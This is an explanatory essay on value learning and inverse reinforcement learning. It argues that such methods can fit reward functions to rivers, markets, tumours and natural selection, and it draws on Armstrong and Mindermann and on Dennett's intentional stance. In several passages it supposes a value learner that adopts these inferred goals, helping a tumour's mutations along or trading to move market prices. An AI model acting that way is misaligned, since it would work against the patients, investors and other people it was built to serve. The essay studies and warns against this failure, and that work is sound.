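# Risks of attributing goals to markets, evolution and other non-agents when learning values

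## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and how a process can be mistaken for a person

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. A value learner is an AI system that works out what people want, mostly from what they do, and then acts to bring it about. Its methods depend on regular behaviour, which natural selection, markets and large organisations also show. A value learner could therefore attribute a goal to a process that wants nothing, and then treat that process as a party whose wishes count.

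### Why anyone wants a value learner

Programmers usually give a system its aim by writing it down. This is easy for chess, where a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a draw zero, but very hard for most things people care about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines an extremely capable machine instructed to cure cancer. The instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

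Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much. Soares discusses an older proposal for a machine that maximises the number of happy faces and voices detected by an automatic recogniser. Such a machine would do best by mass-producing simple smiling puppets. If its makers forbade puppets, it would switch to the next easiest way of raising the same count. Soares suggests that a value learner should instead learn what people want from examples, much as computers learned to recognise cats. Engineers trained those systems on examples because nobody could write down a criterion for a cat.

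De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that the examples used to learn values are mostly examples of behaviour. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much it is wanted, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. The program guesses a reward function, computes how someone who wanted those things would behave, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the guess until the two match.

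Economists have long done much the same under another name. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently developed closely related mathematics. The largest published real-world use of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Their economic example is a study of Danish car buyers. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so there is no record of how buyers there behave under a low tax. The economists estimated buyers' preferences and used them to predict what buyers would do under tax rates that had never been tried. The attraction of inferring preferences rather than copying behaviour is that preferences carry over to new situations.

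*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that there are still few working systems that learn explicit human values. These systems assume that a person's choices approximately maximise some reward, and they infer the reward from the choices. The assumption is much more common than the systems themselves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune chatbots to people's judgements of their answers.

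### The choice formula, applied to a tea drinker and a river

People do not always pick what they like best, so the model has to leave room for lapses. The standard one is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here *a* is one of the options, P(a) is the probability of choosing it, and R(a) is its reward. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by the same factor. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each option's figure by the total for all the options gives the actual probabilities. β (beta) expresses how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For decisions that unfold over time, modellers replace R(a) with the reward now plus the reward expected later, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

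Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics, which gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its possible states. Physicists used the formula to describe gas molecules long before anyone applied it to shoppers' choices.

Now take a person who has tea on 8 days out of 10 and coffee on the other 2. Dividing the formula for tea by the formula for coffee gives

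P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β × [R(tea) − R(coffee)]) = 8/2 = 4

and so

β × [R(tea) − R(coffee)] = ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39

where ln, the natural logarithm, undoes exp. The record fixes only the product. If β is 1, tea is worth 1.39 more than coffee; if β is 2, it is worth about 0.69 more and the person is a steadier chooser. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analyse an estimator that does this very sum. It sets the rewards so that the formula reproduces the observed frequencies, and pins them down by requiring that they add up to a fixed total. With β at 1 and the total at zero, tea gets 0.69 and coffee −0.69.

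Suppose a river splits around an island, and most of the water runs down the left channel on 8 days out of 10 and down the right on the other 2. If "left" replaces "tea" in the formula, the answer is again 1.39. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody believes that the river likes the left channel. The formula includes only the options and how often each occurs, not evidence that something is choosing between them.

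More data will not expose the mistake, because longer observation makes the river's supposed preference look better established. If the days are independent, the estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.8 after ten days and about 0.08 after a thousand days with the same proportions.

The random part of the model does not distinguish a river from a person, even though a person's lapses seem very unlike a river's fluctuations. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, the chooser always takes the best option, and the choices only look random because the observer misses some of the reasons, such as a sore throat or a colleague who has already made a pot of coffee. Unobserved rain in the hills and gravel shifting on the riverbed can make a river's behaviour look random in the same way.

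The assumption of a chooser enters earlier, when someone decides that "left" and "right" are actions and that the river performs them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that IRL can recover a person's intentions from actions but does not settle whether the thing being observed is an agent. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms use one of three models of behaviour: perfectly optimal, optimal with Boltzmann noise, or a relative of the second that favours randomness among good plans. All three describe something that acts on a reward function, so although many reward functions will fit the same record, the algorithms cannot conclude that there is none. This did no harm for Google Maps, because the engineers knew they had collected the trips from travellers.

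### From a fitted number to a claim on the learner

An agent chooses its actions because of what it expects to follow from them. A woman who takes her own tea to work because she expects the office to have run out is an agent, since she would leave it at home if she expected otherwise. An optimisation process reliably moves things towards a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not anything in it represents or wants them. For example, natural selection in a hospital that uses a lot of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, which survive and multiply until most of the bacteria are resistant, even though nothing on the ward was aiming at that.

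In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call things agents "whenever it is useful to describe them as pursuing goals". They include firms and governments, and they accept that the same robot may be an agent while it runs and a lump of metal when it is scrapped. They offer this as a shallow definition for analysing delegation, and it seems fine for that purpose. It would be too broad for a value learner, because natural selection would count as an agent whenever biologists found it useful to describe it as pursuing goals.

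Goal attribution means saying that a system has a certain goal. A chess player who concludes that her opponent wants to exchange queens has attributed a goal. Goal adoption goes further and means giving that goal weight in deciding what to do. A waiter who notices that a regular customer likes tea, and puts the kettle on when she walks in, has adopted the customer's goal. The chess player has not adopted her opponent's goal, and may well use what she has learned to keep the queens on the board.

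Soares points out that people can understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. He uses this example to warn that a machine could likewise understand human intentions without caring about them, so its builders must make it care. But a machine that cared about every goal it could identify would also care about the goals it attributed to natural selection, which people can disregard.

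The reasoning that would lead such a machine astray has four steps. Let G be some goal, such as the spread of genes.

1. Treating the process as if it pursued G predicts it well.
2. If treating something as pursuing a goal predicts it well, then it has that goal.
3. A value learner should give weight to the goals of whatever has them.
4. So a value learner should give weight to G.

Steps 1 and 2 lead to attributing a goal to the process, and step 3 leads from there to adopting that goal. The conclusion follows if "goal" means the same thing throughout, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false or where the meaning of "goal" changes.

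Step 1 is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a river and a stock exchange. Step 2 is a philosophical claim. It resembles the view of Daniel Dennett, who gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. Step 3 is a moral claim, or at least a decision about design, and few people would accept it as stated. Designers can still end up assuming something close to it when they don't specify whom the system is for. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, criticises the usual description of alignment for referring to human values or intentions without specifying whose. Soares wants a very powerful system to serve all humanity and perhaps "all sapient beings", and then asks about children, animals, and past and future people. Rivers and markets are not on that list,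 but they could be included if a designer replaced it with the test "has goals".

The argument depends largely on what "goal" means. Korinek and Balwit define a goal as a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve. If a goal only summarises what behaviour tends towards, step 2 is easy to grant, but it is hard to see why anyone should defer to a summary. Step 3 is stronger if a goal is a wish whose holder can be disappointed, but step 2 then needs far more support than a run of good predictions.

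### Two routes to the mistake

A value learner could observe a process such as a market directly and mistake it for a person. This has not been much of a danger so far, because people select the data and know whose behaviour it records. Some researchers want to remove this dependence on people. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, argue that an AI system in the real world must pick out the agents for itself, and they illustrate the difficulty by asking, "Did the apple *want* to fall off the table?" Their system starts from a program already trained to play a simple game, and counts part of its surroundings as an agent if a variation on how that program works can predict what that part does.

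The experiment used a 15-by-15 grid. The system started with a program that had learned to collect food, then watched a different program, trained to reach the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. Despite the decoy, the system learned to imitate the edge-seeking program, and over five runs it came close to that program's score. But the decoy was about the easiest non-agent to rule out, since a random walk fits no particular goal. A river that favours one channel, or a price that settles where supply meets demand, would be a harder test. The experiment tested only attribution, while the stated aim is a joint policy that merges the system's own policy with those of the agents it has found. Under that plan, a false detection would also affect how the system acts.

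In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke searches raw, unlabelled data for bounded clusters of variables, whose inside and outside affect each other almost entirely through identifiable inputs and outputs. In simulation, the search grouped several separate solar panels, which all responded to sunlight in the same way, into a single agent. Zarncke proposes, but has not yet built, a further stage that would run inverse reinforcement learning on any agent the search finds, whether "human, legal, or artificial". Zarncke also thinks that missing an agent is more dangerous than identifying one that isn't there. That is sensible when looking for a hidden and powerful AI, but the balance changes for a value learner, because it would try to satisfy the preferences of each falsely identified agent at the expense of the people it was meant to serve.

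In the second kind of error, the learner observes only people, as its designers intended, but mistakes the goal of some process for their preferences. Suppose a fast-food chain's tills prompt cashiers to offer a larger drink, and managers dismiss those who ignore the prompt. If a cashier makes the offer 8 times in 10, the formula again returns 1.39, this time as a taste for offering larger drinks. The cashier is making a choice, but the number mostly measures the chain's pursuit of revenue. A learner could infer instead that the cashier wants to keep the job if it knew about the dismissals, but not from the till records alone.

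A learner can also mistake what natural selection favours for what people want. People eat, look for partners and feed their children, and the hypothesis that they want as many descendants as possible fits much of this behaviour. Contraception does not fit, but a learner with no better hypothesis can lower β, its estimate of how rationally people act, and treat contraception as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot separate what someone wants from how well they plan. The learner therefore cannot choose between "wants descendants and plans badly" and "wants two children and plans well" until somebody adds an assumption about what counts as a mistake. The first is a poor theory of human motives. As Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, selection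 favours traits that raise fitness, but organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they cannot maximise it directly. They pursue rewards that correlated with fitness in the past.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* recommends that value learners take their definition of "human values" from evolutionary psychology, which would explain what people value and why, and ideally also when they are wrong. The proposal does not equate human values with fitness. It describes evolved moral intuitions as a rough, partial ranking of outcomes, which is weaker than a reward function. Its account of error needs care, however, because evolutionary theory can show that a habit is maladaptive, meaning that it lowers fitness. A learner that took "maladaptive" to mean "mistaken" would correct people as if natural selection had goals that they should serve.

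The two routes need different safeguards. A rule that only human behaviour may count as evidence would exclude the river and the solar panels, but it would not help with the cashier, whose behaviour is human.

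## Reward functions inferred from tumours and stock markets

Researchers have already used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer reward functions for things that few people would call agents. The clearest cases are a study of bowel tumours and a model of the stock market.

### Tumours as expert demonstrators

A tumour is a mixture of related groups of cells, called subclones, each with its own set of mutations. Mutations arise at random, and the cells whose mutations help them multiply come to outnumber the rest. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Advancing Cancer Research*, Kalantari, Nelson and Chia (2020) wanted to recover the order in which the important mutations occur. They describe cancer as "a complex decision-making process" and model it as one.

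The study compared DNA from tumour and normal tissue in 27 patients with colorectal cancer to find the mutations that only the tumours had. A program then sorted these mutations into subclones and drew family trees that could connect them, with normal cells at the root and the latest subclones at the tips. The study treated each path from root to tip as an "expert demonstration", the usual IRL term for a record of somebody skilled performing a task. It used 215,000 paths, or about 8,000 per patient, all of them inferred rather than observed. One biopsy is compatible with many family trees, so the program produced many candidates.

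IRL also needs states and actions. Here a state was one of 144 profiles of the kinds of mutation a subclone already carried, and an action was a new mutation in one of 1,084 genes linked to the disease. The team assumed that the cells acted almost optimally. They reasoned that cells with unhelpful mutations lose out to their neighbours and never reach the biopsy, so those that do must have acquired helpful ones.

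The surviving cells in a tumour look skilled because the failures have been removed, but no cell chose its mutations. Coin tosses can show the same effect. Suppose 1,024 people toss a coin ten times each, and anyone who throws tails leaves the room. On average one person remains, with a record of ten heads, and an observer who saw only that record might think the person was an expert. Tumours differ in that the mutations that survive often do help cells to multiply.

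Since tumours may develop in different ways, the team did not fix the number of reward functions in advance. Their method is named after a Chinese restaurant with unlimited tables. Each path is a customer who either starts a new table or joins an occupied one, and is more likely to join a crowded table. All the paths at a table share a reward function. The program repeatedly moves paths between tables and adjusts the rewards until each table's reward function explains its paths well. It uses the same choice formula that fits the tea drinker, but with long-run reward in place of immediate reward.

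The best-supported reward function favoured a mutation in the gene APC in normal cells, then one in KRAS, then one in SMAD4. This matches the standard account of colorectal cancer, which dates from 1990. The result is respectable for 27 patients, although the team checked it against that account and not against tumours held out from the fitting.

No one can look up a tumour's true reward function, so Kalantari and colleagues measured their method's accuracy on a simulation. Artificial experts moved around an eight-by-eight grid where a few blocks of squares gave a reward and one move in five did not go as intended. The method was scored on the F1 measure, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.93 when every expert supplied the same number of paths and 0.90 when some supplied far more than others. These scores are good evidence that the method can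 recover rewards from experts that have them, but they are no evidence that a tumour has one, because the test included no case in which the right answer was "no reward".

Other groups want to apply IRL to single cells. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* (2024) proposes to film cancer cells under a microscope, turn the films into lists of states and actions, and infer each cell's reward function. The actions include dividing, moving, staying still and dying, and the candidate rewards include multiplying, invading tissue and surviving drugs. The proposal explicitly assumes that the cell is a rational actor. *Cancer Cells*, from the University of Michigan's institute for computational discovery (MICDE), describes a project there to build the software.

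### The market as a single investor

*Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (Halperin and Feldshteyn, 2018) treats all investors together as one agent and identifies that agent with part of the market itself, whereas financial models often represent a typical investor who faces the market from outside. The paper calls this agent the "Invisible Hand", after Adam Smith's metaphor, and also a "mind" of the market. The agent has only limited rationality because it combines the decisions of a crowd that is partly like-minded and partly divided.

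Their method turns a standard problem around. An investor normally starts with expectations about shares and an attitude to risk, and works out what to hold. Halperin and Feldshteyn start with what the market holds, which is the total value of each company's shares. They suppose that the agent wanted roughly this portfolio, and work back to the reward that would explain it:

reward = expected gain − λ × variance of the gain − trading costs

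Here λ (lambda) measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The model also has a β, which plays the same role as the β in the choice formula, so estimating it would measure how rational the market is. Unlike the tea drinker's choices, the agent's trades can't be observed, so the model has to infer them from their supposed effect on prices. It is also hard to say what those trades could be, because when one investor buys an existing share another sells it, and the market as a whole has bought nothing.

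If the agent changes each holding in proportion to its size, the model reduces to a short rule for the daily change in a company's market value, *x*:

change in *x* = κ × *x* × (θ − *x*) + random noise

The target level θ (theta) depends on outside signals such as news, and κ (kappa) is the speed at which the value returns to the target. Halperin and Feldshteyn say that a user can "forget" how the rule was derived and treat it as an ordinary statistical model of share returns.

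They fit this rule to daily data from 2010 to 2017 for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. To check the software, they first gave the model the next day's actual return as a signal, along with a random signal. As expected, the model left almost no variation unexplained. When they replaced these with signals a trader could actually have, moving averages of past values over about 7 and 15 days, the estimates of κ became much less stable. Of the 240 estimates, one per company per year, 63 are negative, including 23 of the 30 for 2017. A negative κ means the value was moving away from its supposed target.

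Halperin and Feldshteyn attribute the instability to the moving averages, which predict prices poorly. They may well be right, but they treated the bad fit as evidence only against the signals, not against the assumption that the market is an agent with a target. The rule they fitted contains no reward, and they left the estimation of λ and β to later work, so the paper describes a way to measure the market's rationality but reports no measurement.

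Later work has made progress on markets while attributing goals to the participants rather than to the market itself. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, look for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a widely used statistical forecasting technique. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns from experts' trades and treats the market as the environment they trade in.

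### Using a tumour's reward function without serving it

This use of IRL is legitimate, because a compact description of behaviour is useful to a scientist whether or not the thing described has wishes. Rawat and Rust quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued early on, in 2000, that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a list of what the agent does in each situation. Cancer researchers hope to learn which steps matter most to a tumour's growth so that doctors can block them, and no one proposes to increase the tumour's reward. Halperin and Feldshteyn want to value trading signals and monitor the market.

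Researchers can also predict how tumours evolve without giving them a reward function. *Modeling and predicting cancer clonal evolution with reinforcement learning* (El-Kebir, 2023) trained a small neural network to estimate a tumour's next mutation from those already present. The reward in this reinforcement learning was used to train the network and was not attributed to the cancer. The model also estimated how much each mutation helps cells multiply, and in leukaemia these estimates closely matched subclone-size data that had not been used in training.

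A value learner would go wrong if it also adopted the goals it inferred. A hospital system that inferred reward functions from everything it monitored, and tried to satisfy them all, would serve both the patient, who wants to live, and the tumour, whose inferred reward function favours a KRAS mutation. Both functions would be written as R. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how easily the two kinds get the same label, since it uses "reward function" both for the objective of a clinical treatment and for the factors that lead immune cells to "hunt" tumour cells. Unlike the paper's readers, a program that received only the two functions could not tell which described a doctor's aim and which described a cell's movements.

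In the restaurant method, a setting called the discount controls how readily the program opens new tables. In the grid simulation, its highest value produced the wrong number of reward functions. For a cancer researcher, this is an ordinary modelling error, but if a value learner gave weight to every inferred reward function, the setting would affect how many parties it served.

If a value learner inferred a low β for a market, it might try to help the market correct its mistakes, perhaps by trading to push prices towards θ. The investors, whose interests it should have been considering, may not want prices to settle there.

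### Any behaviour maximises some reward function

A reward function did fit the tumour data in these studies, but this doesn't show that tumours or markets have goals, because a reward function can be found to fit any behaviour. One way is to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the thing does in each situation and 0 to everything else it could have done, so that its behaviour earns the highest possible reward. This works equally well for a surgeon, a tumour and a stone rolling down a hill.

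Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes every bias and lapse. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly that behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour.

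The mutation sequence from the colorectal study makes a convenient example. In each state, compare the mutation that the model predicts with all the others. At least three splits give the same sequence:

| Split | What the planner does | Reward for the predicted mutation | Reward for any other mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
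| Rewardless | Follows the sequence whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

The rational, anti-rational and rewardless splits all predict mutations in APC, then KRAS, then SMAD4, and no observation of the tumour could favour one split over another. A value learner that adopted the rational split's reward would help the mutations along, while one that adopted the anti-rational split's reward would try to prevent them. The rewardless split would give it nothing to do on the tumour's behalf, which is the right answer here.

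An inferred reward can be zero everywhere even when the planner is perfectly rational. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this reward is among the functions that can explain the same behaviour, since it makes every course of action equally good. IRL programs usually add a requirement that rules it out. The requirement is sensible for a driver or a shopper, who certainly wants something, but it excludes the correct answer for a tumour, which has no goals.

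Some ambiguities in IRL are harmless or can be reduced. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Watching an optimal agent in many different environments can narrow the possibilities, and Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward will transfer to a new environment even when the data do not fully identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse, because the splits remain even when the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

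Building on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a learner decides to do, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the record. Regret is the shortfall from the best result that the reward function allowed.

### Whether simplicity can pick out the right split

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit their data, cannot do much to exclude the three splits in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for some behaviour takes 1,000 bits, and a small operation such as "apply this planner to this reward" takes 20. Applying the planner to the reward yields the behaviour, so no compatible pair of planner and reward can be shorter than 980 bits. Each of the three splits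 consists of the behaviour plus a few small operations, so it is close to that minimum.

They also conjecture that a realistic account of a human being would be considerably longer. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A realistic account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

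A good objection to this is that a realistic account of a person is certainly complicated, but so is the person's behaviour, and the account's complexity should be compared with that of the behaviour. If people really do have wants and ways of pursuing them, describing these may be the shortest program for the behaviour. The artificial splits would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain that program and add something to it. This small difference can matter a good deal, because under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the odds, so ten bits reduce them by a factor of 1,024.

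The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and that explanation can also be split artificially, into an empty starting condition and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

The comparison with physics is less reassuring for value learning than it seems. Someone who only wants predictions can use any split, because they all predict the same things, but a value learner acts on the reward and discards the planner, so it needs the right split. The anti-rational split is a particular problem because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the length almost unchanged. Whether a program maximises a reward or minimises a loss is largely a matter of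 convention, so a difference of a few bits seems a poor basis for deciding whether to help someone or thwart them.

The objection helps even less when the process is not an agent. Suppose the shortest program for a tumour's behaviour describes random mutation followed by selection and includes no wants. The rewardless split puts that program in a planner that ignores rewards, while the rational split puts it in a reward for doing whatever the program does. The program describes the right mechanism, but the description in which the tumour wants nothing and the one in which it wants exactly what it does still differ in length by only a few bits. A more promising approach is to compare the best goal-based description with a device description, which describes the process without mentioning goals.

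Economists and engineers also reply that some behaviour fits no sensible goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) examines how an observer can tell whether decisions come from a utility maximiser, meaning something that consistently picks the option it values most, and applies the test to detecting radars that adapt intelligently to their surroundings. For example, suppose a shopper buys basket A on Monday although basket B would have cost her less, then buys basket B on Tuesday although basket A would have cost her less. No fixed set of preferences can explain both choices if she always prefers more to less.

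Any behaviour can be explained as pursuing some reward only when the rewards and planners are unrestricted. A test that restricts them can fail, but passing it is still weak evidence of agency. Water that always takes the steepest way down would pass a test of consistency without being an agent. The combined purchases of many shoppers could fail the same test even if each shopper is consistent. A modeller can also rescue a failed hypothesis by allowing for lapses or attributing the goal to something else. For example, the 2024 proposal on cancer cells is to use IRL to find cells that adopt "seemingly suboptimal" behaviour to help the tumour grow, so a cell that does not maximise its own reward can be modelled as maximising the tumour's.

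A learner therefore needs extra assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann reject one candidate, the assumption that human biases were good strategies in our ancestors' environments, because it treats what evolution selected for as what people want.

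It is reasonable to assume that a patient wants something and pursues it fairly competently, and a system trying to learn her values would learn little about her without that assumption. The same assumption can be wrong for things other than people, and Kalantari and colleagues made it about tumours.

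## The intentional stance and what successful prediction shows

A reward function can fit a tumour's mutations, but most people would still deny that the tumour wants anything. Step 2 of the argument is that anything well predicted as pursuing a goal has that goal. This implies that the tumour does want something if the reward function predicts well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came close to defending Step 2, but with conditions that rivers don't meet and natural selection meets barely, if at all.

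### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its moves.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. Predicting when a stone dropped from a window will land requires little more than the height and the strength of gravity. In principle, one could also predict the chess computer's move by tracing the currents through its circuits, but nobody could finish the calculation.

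Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. They expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A programmer could predict the chess computer by following its program line by line. This stance fails when the thing breaks, and a repairer has to go back to physics.

The intentional stance adds the assumption that the thing is rational. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an observer who works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. An observer playing against the chess computer looks for the machine's best move and expects it to play that move. Most positions allow many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so the observer can narrow the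 choice even without identifying a single move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance.

The stance also works to some extent on a thermostat. We can say that it turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett extends the stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

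In 1971 Dennett said only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer helped to predict it, not that it really had them. Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. That is very nearly step 2, although "voluminously" makes Dennett's condition more demanding.

### Patterns that are really there

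Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works even on the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the stance added no predictive power. He needs this reply because some reading in terms of goals and beliefs is always available. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports a mathematical result that every system has one, even if it is trivial. The reward function that gives 1 to whatever a thing does also adds no predictive power, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the behaviour.

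In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the standard more exact with grids of 900 dots. A program prints alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions still needs only about 730 bits, so the stripes are real. If half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so the rule no longer shortens the description and the stripes do not count as a real pattern.

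By this measure, the river that usually takes its left channel also shows a real pattern. If the days are independent, a record of a thousand days at 80 per cent left compresses from 1,000 bits to about 720. But "left on 80 per cent of days" is enough to achieve all of that saving, and adding "because the river likes the left" makes the description longer without improving any prediction.

Attributing a goal to a chess computer makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Dennett imagines one built in the Game of Life, a grid on which a simple rule switches squares on and off. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean tracking a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that the pattern was a chess computer could instead predict its move by looking for a good one.

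Step 2 is therefore more plausible if restricted to the claim that a thing has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts a great deal that simpler descriptions do not.

### What Dennett grants about evolution

Ants carry their dead out of the nest, which keeps it clean. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a philosophy blog post, explains that the ants only react to a chemical cue and have no concept of death or hygiene. The behaviour still has a good reason, which Dennett calls a free-floating rationale. The post quotes his answer to who recognised the reason: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." Dennett makes a similar point about birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them.

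*Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) holds that explaining why a trait evolved and explaining why a person did something are the same kind of explanation. Dennett is therefore happy to talk about what Mother Nature "had in mind", but he denies that natural selection has foresight. Selection only filters the variants that appear, so a useful one will spread, but its usefulness is not why it appeared.

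Dennett discusses snails with a parasite that castrates them. A biologist might predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replies that they either will or won't, and if they don't, the parasite may wipe out its hosts and itself, or the two may coexist indefinitely. The reasons become clear only in hindsight. This weakens step 1 for evolution, because explaining a trait afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Biologists can make some predictions, such as the spread of resistant bacteria in hospitals, but the intentional stance has a much better record of predicting people.

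Dennett thinks that no system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons, so he would not grant that people have real purposes while evolution has only imitations. He sees only a difference of degree between natural selection and an unimaginative engineer who adopts whatever design happens to occur to him. If asked whether evolution "wants" genes to spread, Dennett could accept the word as a way of describing real reasons, but he would deny that anyone had those reasons or planned the result.

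Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that the intentional stance is more elaborate than selection requires. The stance is informative about people because what they do depends on their beliefs and desires together. A woman who wants tea, for example, will go to the wrong cupboard if she is wrong about where it is. Von Bülow argues that Mother Nature's "beliefs" make no such difference, because she simply does what she "desires". Animals adapted to a cold climate suffer in a warm one because selection has acted only in past environments. A defender could say instead that selection "believes" the future will resemble the past, but that belief never changes, and the first explanation is simpler.

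### Whether the stance admits too much

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should not have counted the thermostat as an intentional system, because it fails what Bennett calls the "unity condition". Under this condition, we may say that an animal wants food only if getting food is what unites behaviours that otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple reflex explains every case, and we don't need to mention wants. An animal meets the condition if it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells.

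Dennett accepts much of this but doubts that it draws a firm line, because a concept that one theorist sees as unifying may strike another as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. He is right about borderline cases, but a difference of degree can still be large. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat could just as easily control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it the ability to see occupants shivering, some knowledge of geography and a way to buy its own fuel, it would become much harder to use for anything except heating a room.

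Natural selection is a harder case for Bennett than the thermostat. Resistant bacteria all survive an antibiotic, but some pump it out and others break it down, so no single chemical account covers them all. The theory of natural selection does cover them all, without mentioning a goal: variants that leave more descendants become more common. Nobody has a comparably short account, free of beliefs and desires, of how a person plans a dinner party.

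### Whether a goal has to be represented

Realists about goals hold that whether something has a goal is a fact about the thing itself, like whether a person has a virus. In the strongest form of this view, which Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires must correspond to structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Successfully predicting something by treating it as having a goal would then be evidence that it has one, but being predictable in this way would not be the same as having a goal. Step 2 would be false, and natural selection would have no goals because it has nowhere to store such a structure.

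Dennett replies that observers first find that the intentional stance works on something, and only then interpret some of its internal states as representations because of how they guide its behaviour. He thinks brains probably use something like an inner language, since they cope with endless new situations using finite machinery. But this is a hypothesis about how people come to be predictable, and disproving it would not show that they want nothing.

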